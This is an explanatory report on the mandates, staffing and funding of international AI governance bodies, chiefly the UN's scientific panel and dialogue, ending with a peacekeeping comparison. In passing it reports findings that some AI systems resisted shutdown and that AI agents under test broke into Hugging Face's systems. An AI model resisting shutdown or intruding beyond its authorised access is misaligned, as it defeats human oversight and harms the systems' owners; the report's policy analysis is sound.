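# Mandates and analytic capacity of international bodies governing advanced AI

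## What are a mandate, a secretariat and an analysis unit?

International bodies are the organisations, panels and forums through which governments deal with problems that cross borders, such as epidemics, nuclear materials or air safety. Each has a mandate, which is the set of tasks, limits and powers that governments give it in a treaty, resolution or law. Most have a secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out the work under the direction of governments. A few also have a team that studies the problem and tells governments how it is likely to develop. Governments have used such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019, and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, since 2023.

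By late 2026 many governments wanted much more than these bodies could deliver. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asked United Nations (UN) member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two months later, 32 states and the Commission had signed, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for talks on a common framework for AI risk, with independent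 evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The existing UN bodies have much smaller jobs. The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews existing research. When member states created the panel in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", a stock phrase for assigning a task without new money. The September signatories want verification, but nobody at the UN has that job for frontier AI. Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps a commitment, by inspection, monitoring or review of records.

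### Taking a mandate apart

Mandates run from a paragraph to a whole treaty, but the same few parts recur. An invented clause for an invented body has all of them:

> The Office shall assess the risks of general-purpose AI models in civilian use, and shall convene the parties when it finds a serious risk. It may request test results from developers. It shall operate for five years, and the parties shall review its work in the fourth.

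**Subject matter.** The words "general-purpose AI models in civilian use" define what the Office may examine. They cover a commercial coding assistant but not a missile guidance system. They could be read either way for a commercial model that an army licenses, and the parties would have to settle the question. Such limits can be easy to miss. The General Assembly confined its AI panel to non-military matters in the resolution's preamble, before the numbered paragraphs that list the panel's tasks.

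**Functions** are the actions a mandate authorizes. The Office may "assess" (gather and weigh evidence) and "convene" (bring governments together). It may not set standards for what developers ought to do, verify that developers follow them, or enforce them by imposing penalties. Verification requires a standard to inspect against, and enforcement requires verification, since a penalty would otherwise rest on suspicion.

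Other sources group these functions differently. The *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, groups them into scientific research and consensus-building, norm- and standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement, and the development and spread of the technology. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven models, including emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. The five verbs used here are enough to compare bodies that oversee a technology, but they don't cover bodies that would build or distribute it.

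A mandate can be wide in subject but narrow in function. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Guterres told the UN panel's members their mandate was "intentionally broad", running from frontier systems to effects across whole economies. He was describing the panel's subject matter; its functions extend little beyond the first verb.

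**Powers to obtain information.** Under the invented clause, the Office "may request" test results, and a developer may decline. If the clause instead said "developers shall provide test results within thirty days", the Office would have a legal claim to the results, but it would still depend on the developer's own account of its tests. It would not need to rely on that account if it had the right to run its own evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The September signatories were concerned with this problem when they asked companies to give independent evaluators sufficient access to assess risks.

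**Duration and review.** The Office has a five-year term, with a review in the fourth year. The fixed term lets governments close the body if it disappoints them, and the review gives them a date on which to widen or narrow its tasks. However, an office that may close next year will struggle to hire people who have secure jobs elsewhere. The UN panel's terms come up for possible renewal at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

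### Who gives mandates

What a body can do depends heavily on who created it, because nobody can hand over a power they do not have.

States that negotiate a treaty can give a new body almost any power over themselves, including a right to inspect their facilities. But the treaty binds only the states that join it, and changing it later usually requires another round of negotiation and ratification. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes full organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), from treaty secretariats with a more limited mandate, such as the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. It also includes informal groups like the G7, which have no founding treaty.

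The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can create bodies and decide how to fund them. It has no general power to give orders to governments and no power to give orders to companies. A body that the Assembly sets up by resolution can therefore ask an AI developer for data but cannot compel it to answer. This applies to the UN's AI panel and to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting that the Assembly created alongside the panel.

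The Security Council can adopt decisions on international peace and security that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. It uses this authority to send out peace operations, often for a year at a time. On AI, it has mostly listened to briefings, which don't give anyone a task. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, who heads the developer OpenAI, was due to brief the Council in September 2026. Any Council mandate to inspect frontier developers would need the consent of the United States and China, which both hold a veto.

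The European Union differs from the other bodies because its legislature, made up of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, can pass laws that apply directly to companies. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. No UN organ could confer such powers over companies by an ordinary resolution.

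Officials can also start new bodies, but with less authority. Stokel-Walker traces the UN's AI bodies to an advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023. Member states committed to closer cooperation on AI in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, but the General Assembly did not formally establish the panel and the dialogue until August 2025. The standing mandate thus came about two years after the advisory group, and it still includes no power to require information.

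### The secretariat and its money

A secretariat prepares meetings, drafts documents, keeps records and looks after the confidential material the body receives. If the body has a right of inspection, the secretariat also employs the inspectors. Its staff answer to the organisation and may not take instructions from their home governments, at least formally.

A secretariat is separate from the experts it serves. The UN panel has 40 specialists, who serve in a personal capacity and may not be UN employees. Guterres said at a press conference that the panel's support staff come from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

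An international body has two main sources of funding, assessed contributions and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are payments that member states owe under an agreed scale. The General Assembly sets the scale for the UN's regular budget, basing it largely on national income and capping each country's share at 22 per cent. Voluntary contributions are payments that governments or other donors choose to make, and they are "earmarked" when the donor specifies their purpose.

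Suppose the invented Office has a budget of $20 million, with $12 million from assessed contributions and $8 million from voluntary ones. A country with a 5 per cent share of the assessed contributions owes $600,000. If it pays in December instead of January, the Office waits eleven months for that money. Suppose donors have also earmarked $6 million of the voluntary money for training courses in developing countries. The Office then has at most $14 million for everything else, including analysts, and may lose $2 million of that if a donor's priorities change. The total budget is therefore a poor guide to how many analysts the Office can promise a five-year job.

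Voluntary funding also raises a question of independence. The UN panel's first report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They add that this is not evidence of capture. That seems right, but outsiders cannot check for capture without those details.

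### Four kinds of analysis

Analytic capacity is a body's own ability to collect, check and interpret information. It is largely unrelated to capacity-building, a more common term in UN documents, which means help given to countries. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures that put the number of teams for responding to computer security incidents at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Paying for another team in a low-income country would be capacity-building, but it would not give the UN any new information about frontier models.

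A strategic analysis unit is a permanent team that assesses trends and warns decision-makers, rather than answering single requests. Its work can involve four activities, and a mandate for one does not cover the others.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals use.

- *Reviewing published research* would mean summarising what scientists have written about earlier models of this sort.
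- *Collecting new information* would mean testing the model, questioning the developer or gathering reports from hospitals.
- *Estimating what comes next* would mean judging how soon cheaper models will have the same skill, and how sure anyone can be of that.
- *Giving warning* would mean telling particular health ministries, this week, that they need to repair their systems.

Several proposals for a global AI body would have it review existing research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. A body of this type, with no power to inspect, is an assessment body. Some proposals go beyond reviewing. *International AI Institutions* describes a plan by Kemp and others for a panel that would measure and forecast AI progress, with a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues. It also describes a Global AI Observatory, which Mulgan and others proposed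 in 2023. The observatory would collect facts that aren't in journal articles, using a shared database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems.

Reviewing is particularly difficult in this field because researchers who study digital technologies often face restrictions on data access. Bak-Coleman and others, in work that the same review discusses, contrast this with climate science, where researchers can draw on rich public data. Tucker and colleagues found the problem in the UN panel's first report, where the panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves but relies on evidence from developers and their close associates for its own claims about capability. Reviewing is also slow. The panel itself observed that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary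 report on AI governance* (2026).

The legal obstacle to letting a reviewing body do the other three is that international bodies have only the powers that states give them, plus whatever those powers necessarily imply. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1949 that the UN holds some powers its Charter does not spell out, because the UN could not do its work without them. But in 1996 the Court declined to answer the WHO's question about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the WHO's responsibility for health did not cover it. By the same reasoning, a panel with a mandate to analyse "existing research" can probably invite experts to explain their papers, but a right to test an unreleased model would be much harder to infer.

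The UN panel's mandate is less clear on forecasting and warning. The panel may surely review other people's published forecasts, and its terms don't forbid it to say that a risk is growing. But its reports must be "non-prescriptive", and a useful warning tends to include a recommendation. A warning also needs a recipient, an agreed threshold and a channel faster than an annual report.

The bar also has political reasons. A body that collects information about named companies or countries begins to look like an intelligence service, and the governments it watches may also fund it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom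 from political influence to produce credible ones. Confining a body to published research helps to keep that balance, since governments have less to fear from a summary of journal articles than from an inspection. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because much of the relevant evidence is never published in a journal.

### Who does what now

Six bodies or arrangements currently matter most for frontier AI. Two of them, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, review research. Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the UN panel.

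Several governments have set up national AI institutes to test models, and these institutes cooperate through a network. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that the plan at the 2024 Seoul summit was for the institutes to share good practice and evaluation data, and to work towards compatible testing guidelines. The network is not based on a treaty, and each institute gets its powers and budget from its own government.

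The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) works chiefly on norms. Its members are mostly high-income democracies, and most of the world's countries have no vote in it. In 2019 its members adopted a set of AI Principles, which are not legally binding, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them the same year. OECD staff also track AI incidents through news reports and publish what developers volunteer about how they manage risk, so the new information they provide is limited to what journalists cover and companies choose to disclose. *International AI Institutions* counts the OECD among the smaller clubs that can often move quickly because their members already agree on a good deal.

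Of the six, only the EU AI Office has legal powers to make a developer answer, and those powers cover models offered on the EU market.

| Body | Who created it | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Assess: reviews existing research |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Convene: yearly discussion among governments and others |
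| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024; the EU legislature set the powers it applies | Verify and enforce: supervises providers of general-purpose models |
| Network of national AI institutes | Participating governments, 2024 | Assess: shares and aligns methods of testing |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | Assess: reviews research on general-purpose AI |
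| OECD | Founding states, by a treaty of 1960 | Set standards: non-binding principles for AI |

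## What are the UN's AI panel and dialogue asked to do, and with what means?

The UN General Assembly created both its AI panel and its dialogue in resolution 79/325, a four-page text adopted on 26 August 2025. Ten of the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs cover tasks, membership and timing. The other two, paragraphs 10 and 11, cover staff and money but contain no figures.

### What the panel may do

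Paragraph 1 gives the panel a single function, to write scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel can compare studies that disagree, point out when a result rests on a developer's own tests, and say how much confidence a finding deserves. The Assembly gave it no budget for commissioning research. Because the panel relies on existing research, it can assess an event only after somebody else has investigated it.

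The panel must deliver one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Suppose research showed that outside testers find faults developers miss. The panel could report the finding and describe how several countries use outside testers, but it could not tell governments to require them.

The resolution also mentions thematic briefs. Its wording seems to make them part of the annual report, but the panel publishes them separately. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator who wrote about the panel for the Council on Foreign Relations, also reads the mandate as allowing this, and adds that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny. Without separate briefs, the panel could publish nothing about an event in August until the next annual report.

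Governments can comment on this work, but the resolution has no step at which they approve it. The panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line. Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that it was still unclear whether governments similarly filter the AI panel's reports. Nothing in the resolution would support such a filter, but Oweke points out that the Assembly never specified how the panel should set its rules of procedure, so the question remains open.

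Members serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposes a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. AP (2026) reported that more than 2,600 people applied and that the final 40 include two Americans and two Chinese, the maximum for each country. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and keep the disclosure up to date. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures.

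### What the dialogue may do

The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN meeting. Governments, companies and civil society groups may discuss seven subjects, including safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. The resolution does not provide for the dialogue to adopt decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion.

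Two days is little time for a meeting of this size. If each of the UN's 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the speeches would fill almost ten of the twelve hours in two ordinary UN meeting days. That would leave just over two hours for the panel's presentation, the thematic discussions and everyone who does not represent a government.

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 alongside a summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The panel had released its first report on Wednesday 1 July, leaving delegations two full working days to read it before the dialogue opened on Monday.

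The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are also to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments first promised the panel and the dialogue. These consultations are the only part of the scheme in which governments have to try to agree on anything other than the panel's membership and future.

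### What negotiators added and cut

The panel and the dialogue both began as recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The advisory body proposed that the panel issue an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports on new risks or serious gaps in governance. The General Assembly kept the annual report, replaced the other two with optional briefs, and dropped the reference to gaps in governance.

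The advisory body also proposed two dialogues a year, but the Assembly settled for one. Governments would have used the dialogues to voluntarily share AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. This would have given the UN a modest amount of previously unpublished information, but the resolution omits this task as well.

The largest omission is the small AI office that the advisory body recommended for the UN Secretariat. It would have reported directly to the Secretary-General, supported the panel and the dialogue, dealt with technology companies and coordinated the UN's own agencies, with some staff on loan from those agencies. The advisory body was cautious about cost and wanted the office to draw first on existing UN resources. But it counted "pre-negotiated funding" among the advantages of placing the office in the Secretariat, which implies some kind of budget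 line. The Assembly did not create the office, and instead told the Secretary-General to draw on capacities across the UN system, including a working group in which the agencies already discuss AI.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution. The second, third and fourth revisions of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* show where governments sought changes.

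| Point | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Calls the Global Digital Compact non-military | Resolution "does not touch" military AI | Limits the activities of the panel and dialogue to the non-military domain | As draft 4 |
| Disclosure of interests | Encourages it | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it |
| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
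| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Publishing donors' contributions | No mention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next step on governance | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |
| Future of both bodies | Review is certain | Assembly "may" decide | Assembly "may" decide | Assembly "may" decide |

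Governments tightened the rules on who sits on the panel and who pays for it. Draft 3 made disclosure of interests compulsory. Draft 2 had covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but later texts mention only conflicts. In draft 3, the UN General Assembly also added working groups and informal consultation with outside experts, both of which make the panel's job easier.

The provision on the next step in governance went through the most versions. In draft 3 it was a resolution, which the whole UN General Assembly would have had to adopt. In draft 4 the Assembly changed it to a declaration that companies and others could also endorse. The final text doesn't specify what form the "common understandings" should take, so a short paragraph of generalities would satisfy it.

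The two phrases that most restrict the panel barely changed. In all four texts, its assessments cover "existing research" and its support comes from "existing resources".

### How "within existing resources" works

Under rule 153 of the UN General Assembly's rules of procedure, a committee may not recommend a resolution that involves spending unless the Secretary-General has estimated its cost. The Assembly may not vote on the resolution until its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has had a chance to state the resolution's effect on the budget.

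The estimate is a statement of programme budget implications. UN budget officials work out which meetings, documents, travel and posts the draft would require, and how much of that the approved budget can absorb. An expert group, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, examines the figures before the Fifth Committee takes them up. Suppose officials estimate that a draft would cost $2 million and that the Secretariat can absorb $500,000. If the Assembly agrees, it appropriates the other $1.5 million, which member states pay through their assessed contributions. A country at the 22 per cent ceiling would owe $330,000.

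Such statements are routine. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* records one from 2024, attached to a draft on international tax cooperation that Nigeria introduced for the African states. The committee approved the draft with 125 votes in favour, so a proposal with a stated cost can still be approved.

When sponsors put the words "within existing resources" in a draft resolution, they declare in advance that the Secretariat can absorb all the costs. If no statement of new costs follows, the Assembly appropriates nothing and creates no posts. The work still takes staff time, so managers can move people from other tasks, borrow them from other organisations, look for donors or do the work less thoroughly. The Advisory Committee warned in 1999 that the phrase harmed the implementation of activities, and urged delegations to avoid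 it. They have kept using it, probably because it gives governments that dislike a new body, or dislike paying, one less reason to object.

Paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325 says "within existing resources and mandates". The words "and mandates" mean that offices get no new authority by supporting the panel. Oweke's account suggests why governments wanted this limit. He writes that UN agencies with overlapping roles in digital policy compete for a shrinking pool of donor money and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others.

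In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres held a press conference to present his list of 40 names. According to the UN transcript, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read paragraph 10 aloud and said they both knew there were no resources. He said the AI dialogue would take place in July, the same month the UN expected to run out of money, and asked how a system with no money would support the panel.

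Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the purpose was of global interest. He expected member states to pay their dues and to change the financial rules that were draining the UN's cash. He replied that "obligations are obligations" when the journalist asked why he thought the United States would pay.

### The staff, the donors and the cash

As Guterres had expected, donors contributed: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by a technology fortune. Paragraph 11 had invited such gifts on condition that they be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The panel's first report names the donors but not the sums. This arguably meets the condition, but it leaves unclear whether each donor gave cash or lent staff.

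Amandeep Gill, the envoy who heads the UN's digital office, coordinates the staff, who come from his office, the ITU and UNESCO. Neither the resolution nor Guterres's announcements give the number of staff or how much of their time goes to the panel. It is therefore impossible to say what one report costs, or whether the panel could produce a second brief in a busy month.

The arrangement also differs from what governments intended. Oweke writes that member states pointed to the wider group of agencies because they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the digital office. The agencies did get a share of the staffing, but the digital office has the coordinating role, and Tucker and colleagues place the secretariat within it. Because there was no money for a separate secretariat, the work was likely to go to an office that already had staff working on the subject.

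The "existing resources" have been shrinking. Massoud (2026), in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*, reported that Guterres had told member states in a letter that the UN might run out of cash by July. Members had paid only 76.7 per cent of their assessed contributions in 2025. The United States owed $2.196 billion to the regular budget alone and accounted for about 95 per cent of all the money owed to the UN. China had paid in full, though often late in the year. The UN is not allowed to borrow from banks, and salaries take about 70 per cent of the regular budget, so a cash shortage soon reduces staffing.

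The Assembly had already cut the 2026 regular budget to $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent below the previous year. On 1 January the UN abolished some 2,900 posts, according to Foreign Policy in Focus's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). Even with the smaller budget, members owed $2.8 billion to the regular budget by the end of April, as Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reported, and the UN had begun the year with no reserves.

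Guterres did get his rule change. The old rule obliged the UN to return unspent money to member states, even money it had never received. If the Assembly approved a budget of $100 million, and members paid $77 million that the UN spent in full, the missing $23 million still counted as unspent. The UN had to credit it against members' later bills, which reduced its income a second time. The Assembly ended this on 30 June 2026, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported. The UN's headquarters stayed open in August, although one official had warned that it might close.

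The change stopped one loss of funds but did not make member states pay their dues. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) warned in July that severe funding problems remained. On 20 October, The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reported that India still called the level of unpaid dues unacceptably high.

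The ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, so the UN Secretariat's cash shortage doesn't directly remove the staff they lend. The digital office is more exposed because it is part of the Secretariat. The more the office's budget shrinks, the more the panel depends on its four donors.

### What the panel has produced

The panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published its first report about four months later. Oweke puts the equivalent cycle at six to seven years for the climate panel and three for the biodiversity panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to security, human rights and child safety. It warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel also found that some systems had resisted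 attempts to shut them down and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions.

Working quickly made the report less informative. Tucker and colleagues noticed that it presents a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point", without showing where members disagreed. Yet the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its own mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Those words do not appear in resolution 79/325, so the panel has set itself a more demanding task than the Assembly did. Its forty members come from different disciplines and are unlikely to agree on, for example, how fast AI will advance. Recording such disagreements would make the report more useful to ministers, though it would take longer to write.

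The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covers a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief treats the incident as evidence about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

The brief shows the mandate working well in one respect, since an annual assessment body responded to a major event in a little over two months. It could do so only because others had already investigated, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and published its findings in August. If OpenAI had kept outsiders from investigating, the panel would have had little research to synthesise.

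Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) sharply criticize the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, in a badly secured test, and that talk of misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model. They would have preferred the panel to focus on corporate liability. They say the brief discusses liability as a way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity, then lists difficulties with it, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

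The critics have a point about emphasis, and about a brief that uses the language of human motives to describe text written by AI agents, though the panel says it uses such words as shorthand. Some of what they object to may still come from the mandate, since a non-prescriptive body can describe liability and its difficulties but cannot conclude that governments should hold OpenAI liable. The panel is free to choose its topics, however, and Tucker and colleagues had already asked it in July to publish its method for choosing them.

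### Does the military exclusion cover hacking?

The Assembly excluded AI "for military purposes", so the limit depends on how a system is used. A limit based on use is poorly suited to cyber capability, because the same model can find the same software flaw for a hospital, a criminal or an army.

The panel may assess research on how a bank uses a model to find weaknesses in its own systems, or how a gang uses one to break into those systems, but not on how an army uses one to shut down an enemy's power grid. A civilian intelligence agency that uses a model to steal documents from a foreign ministry is harder to classify, because the operation serves a state but isn't clearly military.

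The Hugging Face brief gives a partial answer. The agents were carrying out an intrusion, the kind of ability that interests armed forces, and the panel examined it because the setting was a civilian company's test. The panel can presumably keep assessing what models can do in cyberspace, as long as it draws on civilian cases. It will have much more trouble assessing who is likely to use that ability and against whom, because an assessment that excludes armed forces omits some of the best-funded potential users.

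It is uncertain how much the exclusion limits the panel in practice. Much of the evidence on military hacking is secret, so a body that reviews existing research would not have seen it anyway. The exclusion matters more for public evidence, such as a security firm's technical report that attributes an attack to a military unit. The panel could use the technical findings but would have to decide whether it could discuss the attribution.

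Guterres has left the boundary of the panel's work unsettled. In February, when an Al Jazeera reporter asked him about AI in war zones such as Gaza, he called the weaponisation of AI a major concern and said he hoped the panel would help "to clarify what exactly is happening". Taken literally, he was hoping for work that the Assembly had ruled out six months earlier.

The resolution names nobody to decide such cases, so the panel has to decide them itself. Governments can comment up to twice a year, and the same governments will decide the panel's future, which gives it a reason to stay well within its limits. A government that wanted the panel to avoid a subject could make the subject look risky without having to win a legal argument.

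### The dispute over independence

Governments agreed easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it is, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, so a panel without any of them would lose expertise. The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is disclosure. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. The resolution would allow either approach, and the panel's first report included no declarations.

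In September the argument turned from the panel's members to financial interests. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models it assesses, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This contrasts with Guterres's assurance to the panel's first meeting, as recorded by the United Nations, that its independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards". Conflicts of interest weaken the case for asking the public to take those safeguards on trust, though they do not show that a donor influenced any finding.

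Negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted states to have a light role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely won. Three of the four donors are now rich governments. One of them, Spain, also led the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. This isn't necessarily improper, since somebody has to pay and few others have offered. But a developing country that lost the argument over guidance could fairly ask why governments may fund the panel but not advise it.

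Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output, and that a firewall separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so the criticism does not come from the panel's opponents. The pool would cost almost nothing. The firewall would be harder to set up with existing resources, because the panel's support staff also work for offices that promote their own policies.

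### The American objection and the question of renewal

The United States objects to the panel's existence. On 12 February 2026, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the list of 40 nominees, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to one nominee, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, but the Assembly was voting on the whole list.

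The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP quoted her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which does not allow the panel to make recommendations. Her complaint that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" has more merit, because the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the candidates and now staff the secretariat.

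The United States' rejection of the panel has not stopped its work, and two Americans sit on it, but the rejection makes the panel's limits more serious. Many of the leading frontier AI developers are American, and their government has given them no reason to volunteer information. The United States also owes most of the UN's unpaid contributions.

Paragraph 12 says only that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies at its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027. It doesn't say what happens if the Assembly does nothing. The current panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, which suggests the panel would continue, but an opponent could argue that its terms of reference had lapsed.

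In late November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The draft's title, as given in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), offers support for the functioning of the panel and the dialogue. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and does not cover military uses. Sputnik counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release, gave 47 and reported objections from the United States and the European Union. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

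The margin would matter if supporters tried to put the panel on the regular budget. Under the UN Charter, budgetary questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. A majority like February's would easily meet that threshold, but a vote of 79 to 57, about 58 per cent, would not. However, the two votes were on different texts. European governments that opposed the Russian draft had voted to appoint the panel nine months earlier, and they might well support a budget for it in a resolution with other sponsors.

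## What happened when UN peace operations were given more tasks than means?

The Security Council writes the mandate of a UN peace operation, the General Assembly approves its budget, and individual governments decide whether to send soldiers, since the UN has none of its own. The Council can therefore give a mission a task without knowing who will carry it out, much as the Assembly gave the AI panel a task without deciding who would pay for it. Governments have seen the results in peacekeeping for decades and have tried several remedies.

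### The Bosnian safe areas

In April and May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the Council declared Srebrenica and five other besieged towns "safe areas". Bosnian Serb forces had surrounded Srebrenica, and most of the people trapped there were Bosnian Muslims. In June, in resolution 836, the Council told UNPROFOR, the UN's force in the region, to deter attacks on the safe areas.

Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping for much of the war and later became Secretary-General, described what followed in the *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Shortly after the vote, UN officials told the resolution's sponsors that the task would need about 32,000 more soldiers. The British ambassador insisted on something closer to a "light option" of about 5,000. On 14 June the Secretary-General of the time, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told the Council that UNPROFOR's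 commander wanted roughly 34,000 extra troops to deter attacks by strength, but that the UN could start with 7,600. He warned that the smaller force could not guarantee the defence of the safe areas and would rely on the threat of air strikes.

Four days later the Council authorised the 7,600, which was 22 per cent of the commander's estimate. It did not reduce the task.

Even the smaller force was hard to assemble. None of the sponsors offered more soldiers at first, though France and Britain later sent some. Several Muslim-majority countries offered large contingents, but UN officials doubted that the Bosnian Serbs would let them deploy. When UNPROFOR's commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to Srebrenica, the battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government.

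Governments also disagreed about what they had voted for. According to the United Nations report, Russia's representative said that UN forces would now stop any attack on a safe area by all necessary means. The American representative called the resolution an intermediate step and said her government had no illusions about it. UN officials then told UNPROFOR that the sponsors did not expect it to repel an assault, and that it was to deter one mainly by being present.

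In July 1995 about 2,000 Bosnian Serb soldiers with armour and artillery advanced on Srebrenica. The Dutch battalion there had 150 fighting men with light weapons. Its commander asked several times for air support, but his superiors did not act in time. The attackers took the town and, within days, murdered some 8,000 men and boys. International courts later ruled that the killings were genocide.

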